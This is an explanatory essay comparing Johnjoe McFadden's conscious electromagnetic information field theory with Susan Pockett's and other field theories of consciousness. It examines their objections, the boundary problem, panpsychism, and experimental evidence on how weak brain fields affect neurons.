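# Johnjoe McFadden's electromagnetic field theory of consciousness compared with Susan Pockett's and other field theories, and the main objections

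## What do McFadden and Pockett say consciousness is, and where do they disagree?

Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness place conscious experience in the brain's electromagnetic (EM) field rather than in the nerve cells that produce it. Two of the most developed versions come from Johnjoe McFadden, a biologist at the University of Surrey in England, and Susan Pockett, a neuroscientist at the University of Auckland in New Zealand. They reached the idea independently, and each published a book on it in 2000. They agree that experience is physical but not made of matter, and that programming an ordinary computer will not create it. They disagree about what effect a conscious field has on the brain.

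Others had thought of the mind as a field before McFadden and Pockett. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, proposed electrochemical "brain fields" with the same structure as what a person perceives. McFadden (2023) recounts in *Carving Nature at Its Joints* that the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet each suggested a unifying field in the brain in the 1990s, but neither identified it with any field known to physics. In their books of 2000, McFadden and Pockett chose the brain's electromagnetic field, which hospitals were already measuring every day.

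### Neurons and their fields

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) more negative than the fluid outside. Other neurons raise or lower this voltage across the membrane at synapses, the junctions where one cell releases chemicals onto the next. The membrane also contains voltage-gated ion channels, proteins with an electrically charged part that moves when the voltage changes, opening or shutting a pore. Once the voltage climbs to a threshold, enough channels open for positive ions to rush in, which opens more channels. The neuron then fires, sending a brief pulse called an action potential down its output fibre to the next synapses. The channels respond to the voltage across the membrane whether a synapse changes it or an electric field in the surrounding fluid changes it slightly.

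Neurons produce such fields. When positive ions enter a cell at a synapse, they leave the fluid there slightly negative, and an equal amount of positive charge flows out of the cell elsewhere. The main type of cell in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, is the pyramidal cell. Each has a long input branch, and these branches stand side by side, so their small fields point the same way and can add up if the timing is right. Ten thousand equal sources active in step have ten thousand times the effect of one, but if they are active at random moments, the total is typically only a hundred times as large because most of it cancels. Synchronous firing, in which many neurons fire at the same moment, therefore dominates the brain's field. An electrode inside the tissue records the slow voltage changes from nearby synapses as a local field potential (LFP). Electrodes on the scalp record a fainter,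 more blurred signal, the electroencephalogram (EEG).

The brain's electromagnetic field interests theorists of consciousness because of two puzzles. The binding problem is how information handled in separate parts of the brain becomes one unified experience. Jones and Hunt (2023) point out in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia* that colour and shape travel through separate visual circuits, with few if any synapses between them, and that these circuits do not converge on any central visual area, yet people see coloured shapes. The hard problem is why any physical process should come with experience at all. McFadden and Pockett both offer the field chiefly as an answer to the binding problem.

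Synchrony seemed to be a clue to binding before either book appeared. The neuroscientists Kreiter and Singer recorded from neurons in monkeys that responded to two moving bars. The neurons fired in step when the bars moved together but not when they moved in different directions, as if synchrony marked the bars as one object. But a neuron delivers the same pulses whether or not a distant neuron fires at the same instant, so it was unclear how the brain could detect or use the coincidence. McFadden (2002), in *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field*, proposed that synchrony strengthens the field, which then acts on neurons.

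### McFadden's loop

McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) field theory describes a loop between neurons and the brain's electromagnetic field. Neurons firing in synchrony put information into the field, where the contributions of many neurons overlap and scattered information is combined in one physical thing. The field then shifts the membrane voltage of neurons within its reach. Most are too far from their firing threshold for this to matter, but the shift may determine whether a neuron just below threshold fires. McFadden calls the field's effect on neurons "download".

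The argument depends most on its middle step, which McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, explains with an AND gate, a basic component of computers. An AND gate has two inputs and one output, and the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Engineers would say that the gate integrates two pieces of information, but McFadden replies that it does so only in time. The output appears a moment after the inputs, which may have changed by then. A single output bit also cannot contain both inputs, because an output of 0 is compatible with three different pairs. So no single physical state holds the integrated information at any moment. The same is true of a computer that recognises a face in a photograph, since its first gates may be processing the next photograph by the time it outputs a name. It is also true of chains of neurons.

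With a field instead of wires, two transmitters either oscillate (1) or stay still (0), and a receiver responds only when both oscillate. Their fields overlap throughout the surrounding space, so the receiver would work anywhere in it. McFadden describes this as integration in space. Both inputs are physically present together, at the same time, wherever the fields overlap, and he thinks the unity of experience is this kind of unity.

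The contrast is weaker than the example suggests. The field at any one point is a sum, and different inputs can give the same sum, so a receiver there cannot recover both inputs any better than it could from the output of an ordinary AND gate. McFadden accepted in 2002 that many patterns of firing would produce the same field, so that nobody could work back from the field to the neurons. The field does contain many contributions spread through one region at one time, but the gate example does not establish that this amounts to the unity people find in experience.

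McFadden holds that only part of the brain's electromagnetic field is conscious. *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory* (McFadden, 2002) defines consciousness as the part of this field that is "downloaded to motor neurons" and can therefore communicate its state to the outside world. Despite this wording, McFadden thinks the field affects motor neurons only indirectly. It acts on neurons in the cortex that initiate speech and other actions, or that lay down memories a person may report later. Ordinary nerve signals then carry the effect to the motor neurons, which drive muscles and may lie outside the brain.

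McFadden needs such a filter because, by his figures, the field carries far more information than conscious thought does. Every action potential disturbs the field, so he reasons that it must carry information about as fast as cortical neurons produce pulses, roughly 10^12 bits per second. For conscious thought he takes a figure of about 40 bits per second from *The User Illusion*, a popular book by Tor Nørretranders. Any theory that equates consciousness with the whole field has to explain what happens to the rest. McFadden argues that neurons do not pick it up. The field shifts membrane voltages by a millivolt at most, while those voltages range over about 130 millivolts, so at any given moment fewer than one neuron in a hundred should be close enough to threshold to respond.

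As he says, this estimate is crude, and it accounts for only a small part of the mismatch. A hundredth of 10^12 is still 10^10, about 250 million times the 40 bits he wants to end up with. Nearly all of the filtering would have to come from the need for synchrony and the requirement that the information reach speech, action or memory. The definition does specify where to draw the line, but these figures don't yet show that it is the right place.

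McFadden's favourite example is a driver going home who steers, changes gear and watches the traffic while thinking about the day, without noticing the driving. Then a child steps into the road, and the driver is suddenly conscious of the child, the road and the pedals. According to the cemi theory, the neurons that run the routine are far from their firing thresholds, so the field cannot affect whether they fire. The surprise makes neurons fire in synchrony, which strengthens the field. It also brings some neurons in the motor pathway close to threshold, where even a weak field can determine whether they fire. McFadden says people experience this influence on their actions as free will, but he does not mean that it escapes causation, since earlier neural activity produces every fluctuation of the field.

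### Pockett's identity claim

Pockett's central proposal, in *The Nature of Consciousness* (2000), is that consciousness is "identical with certain spatiotemporal patterns in the electromagnetic field". This is a strict identity theory: the pattern is the experience, as lightning is an electrical discharge, and does not merely cause or accompany it. In her theory, a sound of 500 cycles per second feels different from one of 1,000 because the auditory cortex produces a different pattern for each.

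For Pockett, binding needs no special mechanism. When someone watches a red balloon drift past, one part of the pattern is the experience of red, another is the experience of a balloon shape, and a third is the experience of movement. Without the third, the balloon would appear still. Pockett counts every conscious pattern in a person's brain at a given moment as part of that person's experience. This unity is looser than McFadden's, because the parts belong together only by being in the same brain at the same time. It also fits poorly with Pockett's later insistence that each pattern fades out within a few millimetres, since nothing but their shared location in one brain would then join the red to the balloon shape.

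By 2017, in *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process*, Pockett had narrowed the claim to spatial patterns of local field potentials and supported it with an argument from timing. Signals from the senses reach the cortex within about 20 milliseconds and spread forward to other areas. At around 80 to 100 milliseconds, activity returns to the sensory area where it first arrived. If experimenters interrupt that return with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse that induces currents in the brain, the person does not consciously perceive the stimulus.

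Pockett finds an anatomical difference between the two passes. Incoming signals mostly go through star-shaped cells whose branches point in all directions, so their fields cancel. Returning signals arrive at the aligned branches of pyramidal cells, whose fields add. Large local field potentials therefore appear in the same place and at the same stage as experience. But so does the returning synaptic activity that generates them, and someone who attributes consciousness to neurons can credit that activity instead. The timing makes Pockett's hypothesis reasonable, and she claims no more than that at this point.

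Strength alone cannot make a field conscious, because dreamless sleep produces very large slow waves. In 2002 Pockett called the conscious patterns "yet-undefined", and McFadden objected that her theory, unlike his, lacked a definition. She has since proposed that these patterns have a particular layered shape. She still defines conscious fields by their structure, while McFadden defines them by what they do.

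### How Pockett changed her mind

The two theories were closer in 2000, when Pockett's book claimed that the field could affect behaviour. She argued that if a conscious decision to move a finger cannot help to move it, then consciousness is an epiphenomenon, a product of the brain that has no effect on it, and few people can believe that of themselves. Because EM fields influence neurons, a theory that identified consciousness with a field could explain how the mind moves the body, and she counted this as evidence for the theory.

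Pockett withdrew the claim two years later, in a commentary in the same issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as McFadden's first paper. She argued that field patterns smear as they pass through tissue and could hardly keep enough structure to direct neurons in distant regions. She also cited Libet's finding that brain activity builds up before people report an intention to move. In *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, Pockett (2012) recalls that the objection seemed fatal for a while, because if consciousness directly causes voluntary behaviour and these field patterns cannot, then consciousness is not these field patterns.

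Pockett responded by rejecting the first premise. She cites cases collected by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which people act without any feeling of willing the act, or feel that they willed something an experimenter made happen. From these and similar findings she concludes that consciousness does not initiate voluntary actions, so a conscious field need not do so either. The cases show that the feeling of willing is a poor guide to what started a movement, but not that seeing a child in the road has no part in braking. Pockett allows for conscious long-term planning but denies that consciousness starts and steers the movement itself.

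In 2017 Pockett wrote that conscious patterns in the field can act on the neurons that generated them, and must do so if anyone is to report an experience. She thought they could not act directly on the more distant neurons that set off a movement, so ordinary unconscious signalling has to carry the effect from one group to the other. The usual summary of the dispute, that McFadden's field acts and Pockett's does not, therefore goes too far. McFadden put it that way in 2023, when he described her field as "causally inactive".

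McFadden and Pockett disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both say that the field influences nearby neurons and that ordinary nerve signals carry the result to the muscles. They disagree about which neurons the field influences and what role this influence plays in the theory. For McFadden, the neurons include those that initiate actions, so the field can tip a decision. He also makes the influence part of the definition of consciousness, so a field with no effect on neurons is not conscious. Pockett uses it only to explain how people come to talk about an experience they would have had without it.

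### Who sees the red apple?

A thought experiment from the 2002 exchange, developed from a test in Pockett's book, illustrates this last difference. If experience is a field pattern, a machine could in principle produce "a little lump of middle-C-experience in one corner of the room". The lump could not report anything. But if someone put a living brain in the same spot, the artificial experience might merge with the brain's own, so that the brain's owner heard the note. In her commentary, Pockett said one difficulty was that nobody could measure the brain's field well enough to try anything like this.

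McFadden imagines that scientists have solved the measuring problem, so they know the exact field that goes with seeing a red apple, and that they use a transmitter to recreate it inside another person's head. Pockett expects that person to see an apple, but McFadden argues that her revised theory doesn't justify this expectation. If experience goes with certain fields whether or not they pass information to neurons, then the transmitter generating the field may have the experience instead. For the person to report an apple, the field must pass information to their neurons, and McFadden finds no mechanism for that in Pockett's theory as it stood in 2002. In his own theory, the mechanism is download, in which the field acts on voltage-gated channels and changes the firing of some neurons, so the person reports an apple.

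The first half of this argument is weak. If the experience is the pattern, then it is inside the person's head, because the pattern is there. Under Pockett's rule that any conscious pattern within a brain belongs to that brain's experience, the person would see the apple, not the machine. The second half is stronger, because a field with no effect on neurons would leave someone seeing an apple but unable to mention it, or even to remember it a second later. Pockett's 2017 statement resolves most of this problem. An accurate copy of the pattern would surround the neurons that normally generate it, and she accepts that such a field can act on those neurons.

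The theories still disagree about a slightly different scenario, in which the copied field is in place but a drug keeps the person's neurons from responding to it. On Pockett's account, there is an experience of a red apple, but it can never be reported. McFadden would not call this consciousness, though he grants that such a field has a lesser kind of awareness.

McFadden's 2023 definition of a conscious system also complicates his answer to the original case. He defined it as a system that generates integrated information which then acts on that same system. The transmitter's field comes from outside, so by this definition the person should become conscious of the apple only once that field has stimulated their own neurons to produce a field.

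Because of this difference, they also disagree about which machines could be conscious. Pockett would accept any hardware that produced the right pattern, and suggests that crossing beams of radiation might do it without anything resembling a brain. McFadden requires a machine whose field feeds back into its own computing, which engineers normally take care to prevent. He points to a chip that researchers at the University of Sussex developed by artificial selection, keeping the circuit designs that best told two tones apart. After about 5,000 generations, the chip did the task well using 32 of its 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no wires to the rest of the circuit, yet the chip failed without them, and the researchers' best explanation was electromagnetic coupling between components. The result suggests that selection can put stray fields to use, as McFadden thinks evolution did in the brain,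 though nobody supposes the chip was conscious.

| | McFadden | Pockett |
|---|---|---|
| What is conscious? | Information in the part of the brain's EM field that influences neurons and so can reach speech, action or memory | A spatial pattern of local field potentials, which is the experience itself |
| What separates conscious from unconscious fields? | Download: a conscious field changes neural firing in ways that can lead to report or action | Sufficient strength and the right three-dimensional shape |
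| Does the field cause action? | Yes, by tipping neurons that are close to their threshold | Not directly; it acts on the neurons that generate it, which makes report possible, and unconscious processes start and control the movement |
| What hardware could be conscious? | A machine whose own field feeds back into its computing and output; never a conventional computer | Any device that produces the right pattern, even if the field has no effect on the device |

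## Why should a field be conscious, and how do other field theories answer?

Even if McFadden is right that the brain's EM field gathers scattered information and passes it back to neurons, a critic can still ask why this process should feel like anything. McFadden himself raised this difficulty in 2002, pointing out that a field could do the same work in a system with no awareness. A critic can also ask why, if a field can be conscious, a toaster's EM field is not.

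It is hard to explain both why a field should be conscious and why a toaster's field would not be. If experience is a general feature of fields, or of information, then a toaster seems to have some. If a field is conscious only when it has a special feature found in brains, a field theorist still has to explain why that feature should bring experience with it.

### McFadden's two aspects and three levels

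McFadden begins by asking where information is located. Electrons drift along a wire at about a millimetre per second, yet the signal arrives at nearly the speed of light, so an electromagnetic wave must carry it. He makes the same point about nerves. The ions that produce an action potential cross the membrane at right angles to the signal's path, and the signal itself is a disturbance of the field that travels along the fibre. He argues that even someone who thinks neurons are conscious must therefore place the content of consciousness in the neurons' fields, and that from there it is "a small step" to the field of the whole brain.

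Locating the brain's information in its electromagnetic field doesn't explain why anyone feels it. By McFadden's reasoning, the information in a laptop is also in electromagnetic waves, yet he denies that laptops are conscious.

To explain why a field should be conscious, McFadden draws on David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the hard problem. Chalmers's double-aspect theory says that information has a physical aspect and an experiential one, and that the experiential aspect is a basic fact that nobody can derive from the physical one. In McFadden's version, awareness is what complex information in an EM field "feels like from the inside". When someone hears middle C, for example, their field encodes the sound's frequency of around 256 cycles per second, and the note they hear is that same information experienced from the inside.

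If all information has such an inside, systems can differ only in how they hold it, and in his 2002 paper McFadden distinguishes three levels. Discrete awareness belongs to single particles. An electron may be aware of the little information it contains, essentially its own quantum state, whether it is in a brain or a bowl of soup. Field awareness arises where one field encodes something complex, such as a face, as a whole. Most of the information in the brain's field stays at this level because it never reaches neurons, so natural selection cannot have shaped it. McFadden wonders whether it might be the unconscious. The third level, consciousness, is field awareness whose information is also downloaded to neurons.

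The top level differs from the middle one only in its effects, so any feeling must already be present in the middle. Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues draw this conclusion in *The "Actor Framework" for artificial consciousness* (2025). They define consciousness as there being something it is like to be in a state, and by that definition McFadden's field awareness is already conscious. Download may determine which experiences people can report, but it cannot explain why there are any. It also follows that every person's brain contains a good deal of experience that the person never knows about.

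McFadden's answer to the first question therefore rests entirely on Chalmers's principle. That is a respectable position, since every science treats some facts as basic. But the principle covers information in any medium, so it doesn't depend on electromagnetism. The field adds a reason why a large amount of information should form one experience instead of many small ones. The review *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023) describes a similar split in other field theories, which use panpsychism for the hard part of the problem and EM fields for the easy part. Jones and Hunt, who both defend field theories, concede that on the hard problem these theories have not improved on standard neuroscience.

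### Toasters, television and panpsychism

In 2020 McFadden answered the toaster question by comparing EM fields to matter. People and toasters are both made of matter, but nobody concludes that toasters are alive. Likewise, he argued, only some EM fields are conscious. A conscious field needs enough complexity to encode complex computations and the causal power to transfer thoughts to another conscious being, and a toaster's field has neither.

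The comparison with life is of limited help. Biologists can show how growth and reproduction follow from the way molecules are arranged, and this leaves nothing more to explain about why something is alive. The critic doubts that experience can be fully explained in the same way. McFadden's second requirement is also circular as a definition, because it relies on the idea of a conscious being to say which fields are conscious.

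A television broadcast is a harder case than a toaster, because its field encodes moving faces that a receiver can pick up anywhere in the area. McFadden himself uses such broadcasts to illustrate information integrated in space, and they even carry thoughts from one person to another. In 2002 he called it "meaningless" to ask whether broadcast fields are aware, since they can communicate only what someone has put into the signal. But in the same paper he says that field awareness may occur wherever fields encode complex information, and he attributes it to the fields of an imagined supercomputer as complex as a brain. A broadcast should then be aware too. He later added the requirement that the information act back on the system that generated it, but this would only stop a broadcast from being conscious, not from being aware.

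In 2002 McFadden wrote that "all information possesses an awareness aspect" and extended this to single electrons, which is panpsychism on any ordinary definition. Jones (2013) calls the theory panpsychism in *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*. Jones and Hunt, relying on McFadden's 2002 paper, say more cautiously that the theory "seems to entail a form of panpsychism". In 2020 McFadden denied that his theory implies panpsychism for objects such as toasters.

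He had also apparently dropped the lowest level by then. A molecule of glutamate, a chemical that neurons release at synapses, encodes only facts about itself, such as the angles of its bonds. McFadden now says that awareness "makes no sense" for information of this kind, because the molecule has nothing but itself to be aware of. In 2002 he had concluded from the same reasoning only that a particle's awareness is very limited, not that it has none. He still accepts Chalmers's principle, which makes no exception for matter, and the glutamate example doesn't justify adding one. McFadden is entitled to say that toasters are not conscious in his special sense of the word, but Jones and Hunt are right about awareness as he described it in 2002.

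### The view from a photon

McFadden calls the inside view a "frame of reference", and he means it fairly literally. In physics, two observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether a field is electric or magnetic, and both can be right. McFadden proposes that information and awareness are related in the same way, so that an outside observer finds information where the field itself has awareness. In 2020 he asked readers to imagine being a photon, the particle of light and of EM fields in general. Because photons travel at the speed of light, he wrote, "they experience neither space nor time" between emission and absorption. Percy and colleagues, whom McFadden helped to summarise his theory, say that it derives the unity of experience from the field having no extension in its own frame.

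Relativity gives light no such frame. Light moves at the same speed, *c*, in every frame that the theory allows, so there is none in which a photon is at rest and has a point of view. Einstein did imagine chasing a beam of light, as McFadden mentions, but under the theory he arrived at, nobody can catch one. The popular saying that no time passes for a photon comes from extending to light a formula for clocks moving slower than light. If a clock moves at speed *v* for a time *t*, as measured by someone at rest, it advances by only *t*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 99% of the speed of light that is about a seventh of *t*, and it shrinks towards zero as *v* approaches *c*.

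Chalmers's principle survives this objection, since information could have an inner aspect whatever is true of photons. McFadden's argument that the contributions of many neurons overlap in the field also survives. But the derivation of unity from the field's lack of extension fails. Even if it had worked, it would also have shown that a toaster's field is unified, because the photons that leave a toaster travel just as fast.

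The comparison with electric and magnetic fields has a separate fault. A physicist who knows what one observer measures and how fast the other is moving can calculate what the other will measure. But nobody has a formula that turns "around 256 cycles per second" into the sound of middle C, so the comparison leaves the hard problem unsolved.

### Pockett and the atoms

Pockett doesn't appeal to inner aspects, because she thinks the pattern is the experience. In 2012 she compared asking why the pattern should be an experience to asking a physicist why a certain arrangement of atoms should have the characteristics of matter, a question the physicist would probably not understand. Atoms seem obvious to people today only because they grew up with the idea, but someone in fourteenth-century China would have wanted a good reason to believe that a solid rock consists of tiny, invisible bits of buzzing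 energy. Pockett thinks conscious fields could become just as familiar, though she estimates that the evidence for them is about as strong as the evidence for atoms was in the late seventeenth century.

Pockett is right that strangeness is no evidence against a theory. And if two things are identical, as lightning and a kind of electrical discharge are, no further law is needed to explain why they always occur together. But people had better reasons than familiarity for accepting atoms, whose arrangement and motion explain why ice melts and why a heated gas pushes harder on its container. Jones makes the same point with temperature. Physicists can explain how temperature is just the energy of moving molecules, but nobody can explain how a pain is just a field pattern, however closely the two match. Pockett's analogy therefore fails where she needs it, because her imaginary physicist could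 answer the question and she cannot yet do the same for consciousness.

Pockett's theory better explains why a toaster isn't conscious, because the toaster's field has the wrong shape. In her theory, a conscious field has a layer of negative charge above two layers of positive charge, with a neutral layer between them. She arrived at this shape by asking how the cortical areas that start movements differ from the rest of the cortex, since she believes people do not consciously experience that process. These areas lack one of the usual six layers of cells. She says the shape is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so finding it would not establish that something is conscious.

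Jones, who has a field theory of his own, thinks an identity theory can close the gap if it includes a fuller account of fields. Physics describes how fields affect other things, including instruments, but not what they are in themselves, which might be experience. If so, we wouldn't expect to find a pain on an EEG trace, because the trace records only the field's outward effects. This view leads Jones to treat every particle as made purely of experience, which he admits is strange.

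### What else might make a field conscious?

Libet proposed a non-physical "conscious mental field" that emerges from suitable activity in neurons. In his theory, no instrument can detect the field and no account of physical events describes it, but it acts back on the brain, so a decision can change behaviour. A toaster has no neurons, so it poses no problem for Libet. But as Jones points out, he has to explain how something non-physical can move matter.

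The neurophysiologist E. Roy John proposed that consciousness emerges when a physical, electrical field resonates across a "critical mass of brain regions", including the frontal cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Activity circulating between the thalamus and the cortex draws more and more neurons into the same rhythm.

Whether John's field acts on neurons depends on what counts as acting. He found that separate brain areas can fire together with no time lag. According to Jones, he concluded that the field coordinates them, because nerve signals are too slow to do so. A common input reaching both areas at once could also synchronize them. McFadden objects that the field in John's theory can recruit neurons into a rhythm but cannot pass them any specific information.

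The brothers Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts hold that experience belongs both to the field and to the synchronous firing that produces it. Their theory, operational architectonics, grew out of their own EEG recordings, which they divide into stretches where the signal stays roughly stable. Each stretch lasts between about 100 and 900 milliseconds and marks the lifetime of a temporary group of neurons whose local field is a simple experience, such as a colour or a shape. When stretches at different places on the scalp begin and end together, the simple experiences join into a complex one. They also hold that the mind can act on the brain, though Jones thinks they still need to reconcile this with their claim that the mind is nothing more than the brain's organised activity.

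Their criterion is easier to apply than most. An analyst can compute how often the stretches coincide and test whether chance would explain it, using the usual 5% significance level. But whether a result reaches that level depends partly on how much data the analyst has, so statistical significance can only help detect a joint experience, not create one. The brothers argue that the structure of this activity matches the structure of experience, and that the match helps bridge the gap between brain and mind. Even a perfect match would not explain why the activity feels like anything.

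Barrett (2014), in *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, started from integrated information theory, which is not a field theory. It equates consciousness with the information that a whole system generates over and above its parts. This information is supposed to be the same whoever is observing the system, but the existing measures work only on networks of separate units, and someone has to choose the units. For example, a light sensor with two states, on and off, has one bit of information, but anyone who counts the fluctuating electrons in its wire will get a different figure.

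Barrett's remedy is to measure the information in something fundamental, which in modern physics means fields. He considers only the electromagnetic field suitable for complex consciousness. The strong and weak nuclear forces barely reach beyond an atomic nucleus, and gravity only attracts, so it cannot build complicated structures by itself.

Barrett accepts that his proposal implies a limited panpsychism, with "germs" of consciousness throughout the universe. He argues that since people can be certain only of their own consciousness, a theory should be judged by how well it describes human consciousness. That is a fair reply to anyone who finds conscious electrons absurd. The greater weakness is that he has no formula for the information in a continuous field, so he cannot yet calculate the amount in a toaster or a brain. He also doesn't give the field a separate influence on neurons. He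 calls neurons the scaffolding that sustains complex fields, and doubts that it makes sense to think of the two existing independently.

Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler start from panpsychism. Their general resonance theory assumes that all matter has at least a rudimentary capacity for experience, mainly through its EM fields. They propose that small experiences combine through shared resonance. In their view, things that vibrate at a common frequency exchange information quickly enough to become one conscious entity, while the smaller entities inside it remain conscious too. According to Jones and Hunt, the theory gives the capacity for consciousness over a period Δ*t* as Ω × *f* × Δ*t*, where *f* is the slowest frequency that the whole entity shares. In effect this multiplies an amount per cycle, Ω, by the number of cycles. Hunt and Schooler, like Barrett, can accept that the toaster has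 a trace of experience.

Hunt thinks that the field acts on neurons. Hunt and Jones (2023), in *Fields or firings?*, compare the view that it doesn't to treating the field as a train's whistle, which can change its note without affecting the engine. They conclude that the brain's own field probably has effects, because applying electric or magnetic fields from outside the head changes people's consciousness. This evidence is weaker than the comparison suggests. Such stimulation also acts directly on neurons, so someone who thinks that firing neurons are conscious would expect the same result.

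### Where does one conscious field end?

A field that unites everything within it raises the question of where it stops. This "boundary problem" is to explain why each unified experience has a hard edge, and why the edge falls at the scale it does. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, trace it to work by Rosenberg in 1998. Field theories are especially vulnerable to it because, as McFadden says, "the universe has a single EM field", and that field has no gap between one person's head and the next. Jones asks why people are not telepathic.

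In her 2000 book, Pockett replied that brains lack the antennae to receive one another's experiences. Jones answers that nobody needs an antenna to combine the experiences in different parts of their own brain. Pockett's later point that conscious patterns fade within millimetres rules out telepathy, but it weakens her account of the unity of experience within one brain.

McFadden faces the same difficulty over split-brain patients. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, the patient can appear to have two consciousnesses, although the field is presumably still continuous. McFadden replies that fields weaken quickly with distance. He estimates that the disturbance from one firing neuron extends over about 80 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and includes at most 200 other neurons. For information to spread further, networks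 of neurons firing in synchrony must relay it, and the surgery cuts the relay between the halves.

This accounts for the patients but somewhat weakens the theory. McFadden argued that a field can unify information, whereas neurons passing signals along a chain cannot. If the field needs chains of neurons to hold together across the brain, neurons do much of the unifying.

Many field theories instead draw the boundary with a threshold, so that a field becomes conscious when it is strong or orderly enough to stand out from the background. Percy and colleagues object that a change in the surroundings could then switch a system's consciousness on or off without changing the system itself. Since background noise varies from moment to moment, parts of a supposedly single experience would also flicker in and out of it. A fixed threshold, independent of the background, would need a reason for its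 particular value.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy would look to topology, the study of features such as holes and separate pieces that survive stretching and bending. A region of a field is either closed off or not, so such a boundary would be sharp and the same for every observer. This is still a direction for research, and nobody has shown that the brain's field contains closed-off regions that match people's experiences.

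The boundary is one of seven things that Percy and colleagues want a theory to specify before anyone uses it to decide whether an artificial system is conscious. The others include the minimum condition for any experience, what determines its content and what the conscious entity can do. They scored 21 field theories from 0 to 5 on each, judging detail rather than credibility. Sixteen described a specific mechanism for at least one of the seven, but none had passed a direct experimental test. They did not score the theories on why fields should feel like anything, so a theory could get full marks without answering that question.

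Pockett received the only 4, for her account of how information becomes conscious. McFadden scored 3 on the boundary and on what the field can do, but 2 on the minimum condition, because he requires a complex field without saying how to measure complexity. Possible measures include the range of the field's frequencies, its irregularity over time and the variety of its pattern in space, and a field that is complex by one measure might be simple by another. None of the 21 scored above 2 on what determines the content of experience. Percy and colleagues found that explanations of why some states are pleasant and others painful were either improvised or missing.

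## Are the brain's fields too weak to influence thought and action?

McFadden's and Pockett's theories both require the brain's EM field to affect neurons, McFadden's so that conscious thoughts can lead to action and Pockett's so that people can report their experiences. Neuroscientists have traditionally treated the field as a by-product of neural activity, too weak to matter. In 1951 Karl Lashley and colleagues put strips of gold foil and pins into the visual cortex of monkeys, which should have short-circuited any currents that vision depended on, but the monkeys' vision did not suffer. Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, reply that the field pervades the tissue, so metal in a few places leaves most of it intact. This is a fair defence of fields that act between neighbouring neurons, but it is not evidence that those fields have any effect.

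### How strong is the field?

A neuron responds to the voltage around it only when that voltage differs between one end of the cell and the other, so researchers measure the field as a slope, in millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm). A study of rat brain slices, *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts*, lists field strengths from behaving animals. The slow oscillation, a deep-sleep rhythm of about one cycle per second or less, reaches 1.2 mV/mm. Theta waves, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, typically reach 2 to 4 mV/mm in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. Gamma waves, at 30 cycles per second and above, reach only about 0.5 mV/mm.

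Slopes like these have small effects. According to the review *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation*, a steady field of 1 mV/mm shifts the voltage of a pyramidal cell's body by about 0.2 millivolts. The cell's internal noise is as large, and synapses in a living brain cause much larger fluctuations. McFadden's range for the field's effect, from several microvolts (thousandths of a millivolt) to about one millivolt, is therefore realistic. A resting neuron needs a shift of about 20 millivolts to reach its firing threshold.

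McFadden's estimate that fewer than one neuron in a hundred can respond assumes that neurons' voltages are spread evenly over their whole range of about 130 millivolts. But a neuron reaches the upper part of that range only during an action potential, which lasts about a millisecond. If voltages were spread evenly over the 20 millivolts between rest and threshold, one neuron in twenty could respond. If most neurons stayed close to rest, the figure might be far below one in a hundred.

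The estimate also counts neurons at a single instant. Every neuron that fires first passes through the last millivolt below threshold, so a field too weak to make a quiet neuron fire can still change the timing of one that is already approaching threshold. If synapses are raising a neuron's voltage by 0.2 millivolts every millisecond, a field that adds 0.2 millivolts will make it fire a millisecond early.

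### What applied fields do

Anastassiou and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, looked for such shifts in slices of rat cortex. Ephaptic coupling is the influence of one neuron on another through the electric field between them, without a synapse. The team blocked the synapses with drugs, applied oscillating fields of about 0.7 to 6 mV/mm, and recorded with up to 12 fine electrodes in and around a neuron. The fields changed the neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt. When the team also injected a current that kept the neuron firing, the fields did not change how often it fired, but its pulses tended to occur closer to a particular point in each cycle of the field. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (every pulse at the same point), this tendency was about 0.15 for the strongest field at one cycle per second.

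Networks can respond more strongly to weak fields than single cells can. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, applied weak fields to slices of ferret cortex that were spontaneously generating the slow oscillation. Steady fields of 0.5 to 4 mV/mm made the oscillation faster, and alternating fields of a similar frequency made it more regular. The review *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity* explains that the field shifts each neuron's voltage only slightly but acts on many connected neurons at once. Fröhlich and McCormick also used the slice's recorded activity to control the applied field in real time, which again changed the rhythm. Because equipment supplied this field, the experiment imitated a loop between neurons and their own field.

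Weak applied fields affect living brains too. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations by preferential phase synchronization* found that fields below 0.5 mV/mm could make neurons in three ferrets fire in time with them.

### What the brain's own fields do

Experimenters cut brain tissue in two to distinguish the effects of the brain's own field from those of its synapses. The cut severs every fibre and synapse between the halves, but the field can still cross it.

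Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, cut slices of visual cortex in two and left the halves touching. They used puffs of glutamate to make the slow oscillation in one half faster or slower. In 10 of 16 slices, the rhythm of the other half shifted in the same direction, although this took about 17 seconds and the two rhythms did not become identical. When the team turned one half upside down, the field still crossed the cut but no longer changed the rhythm, as expected if the aligned pyramidal cells are responsible for the effect.

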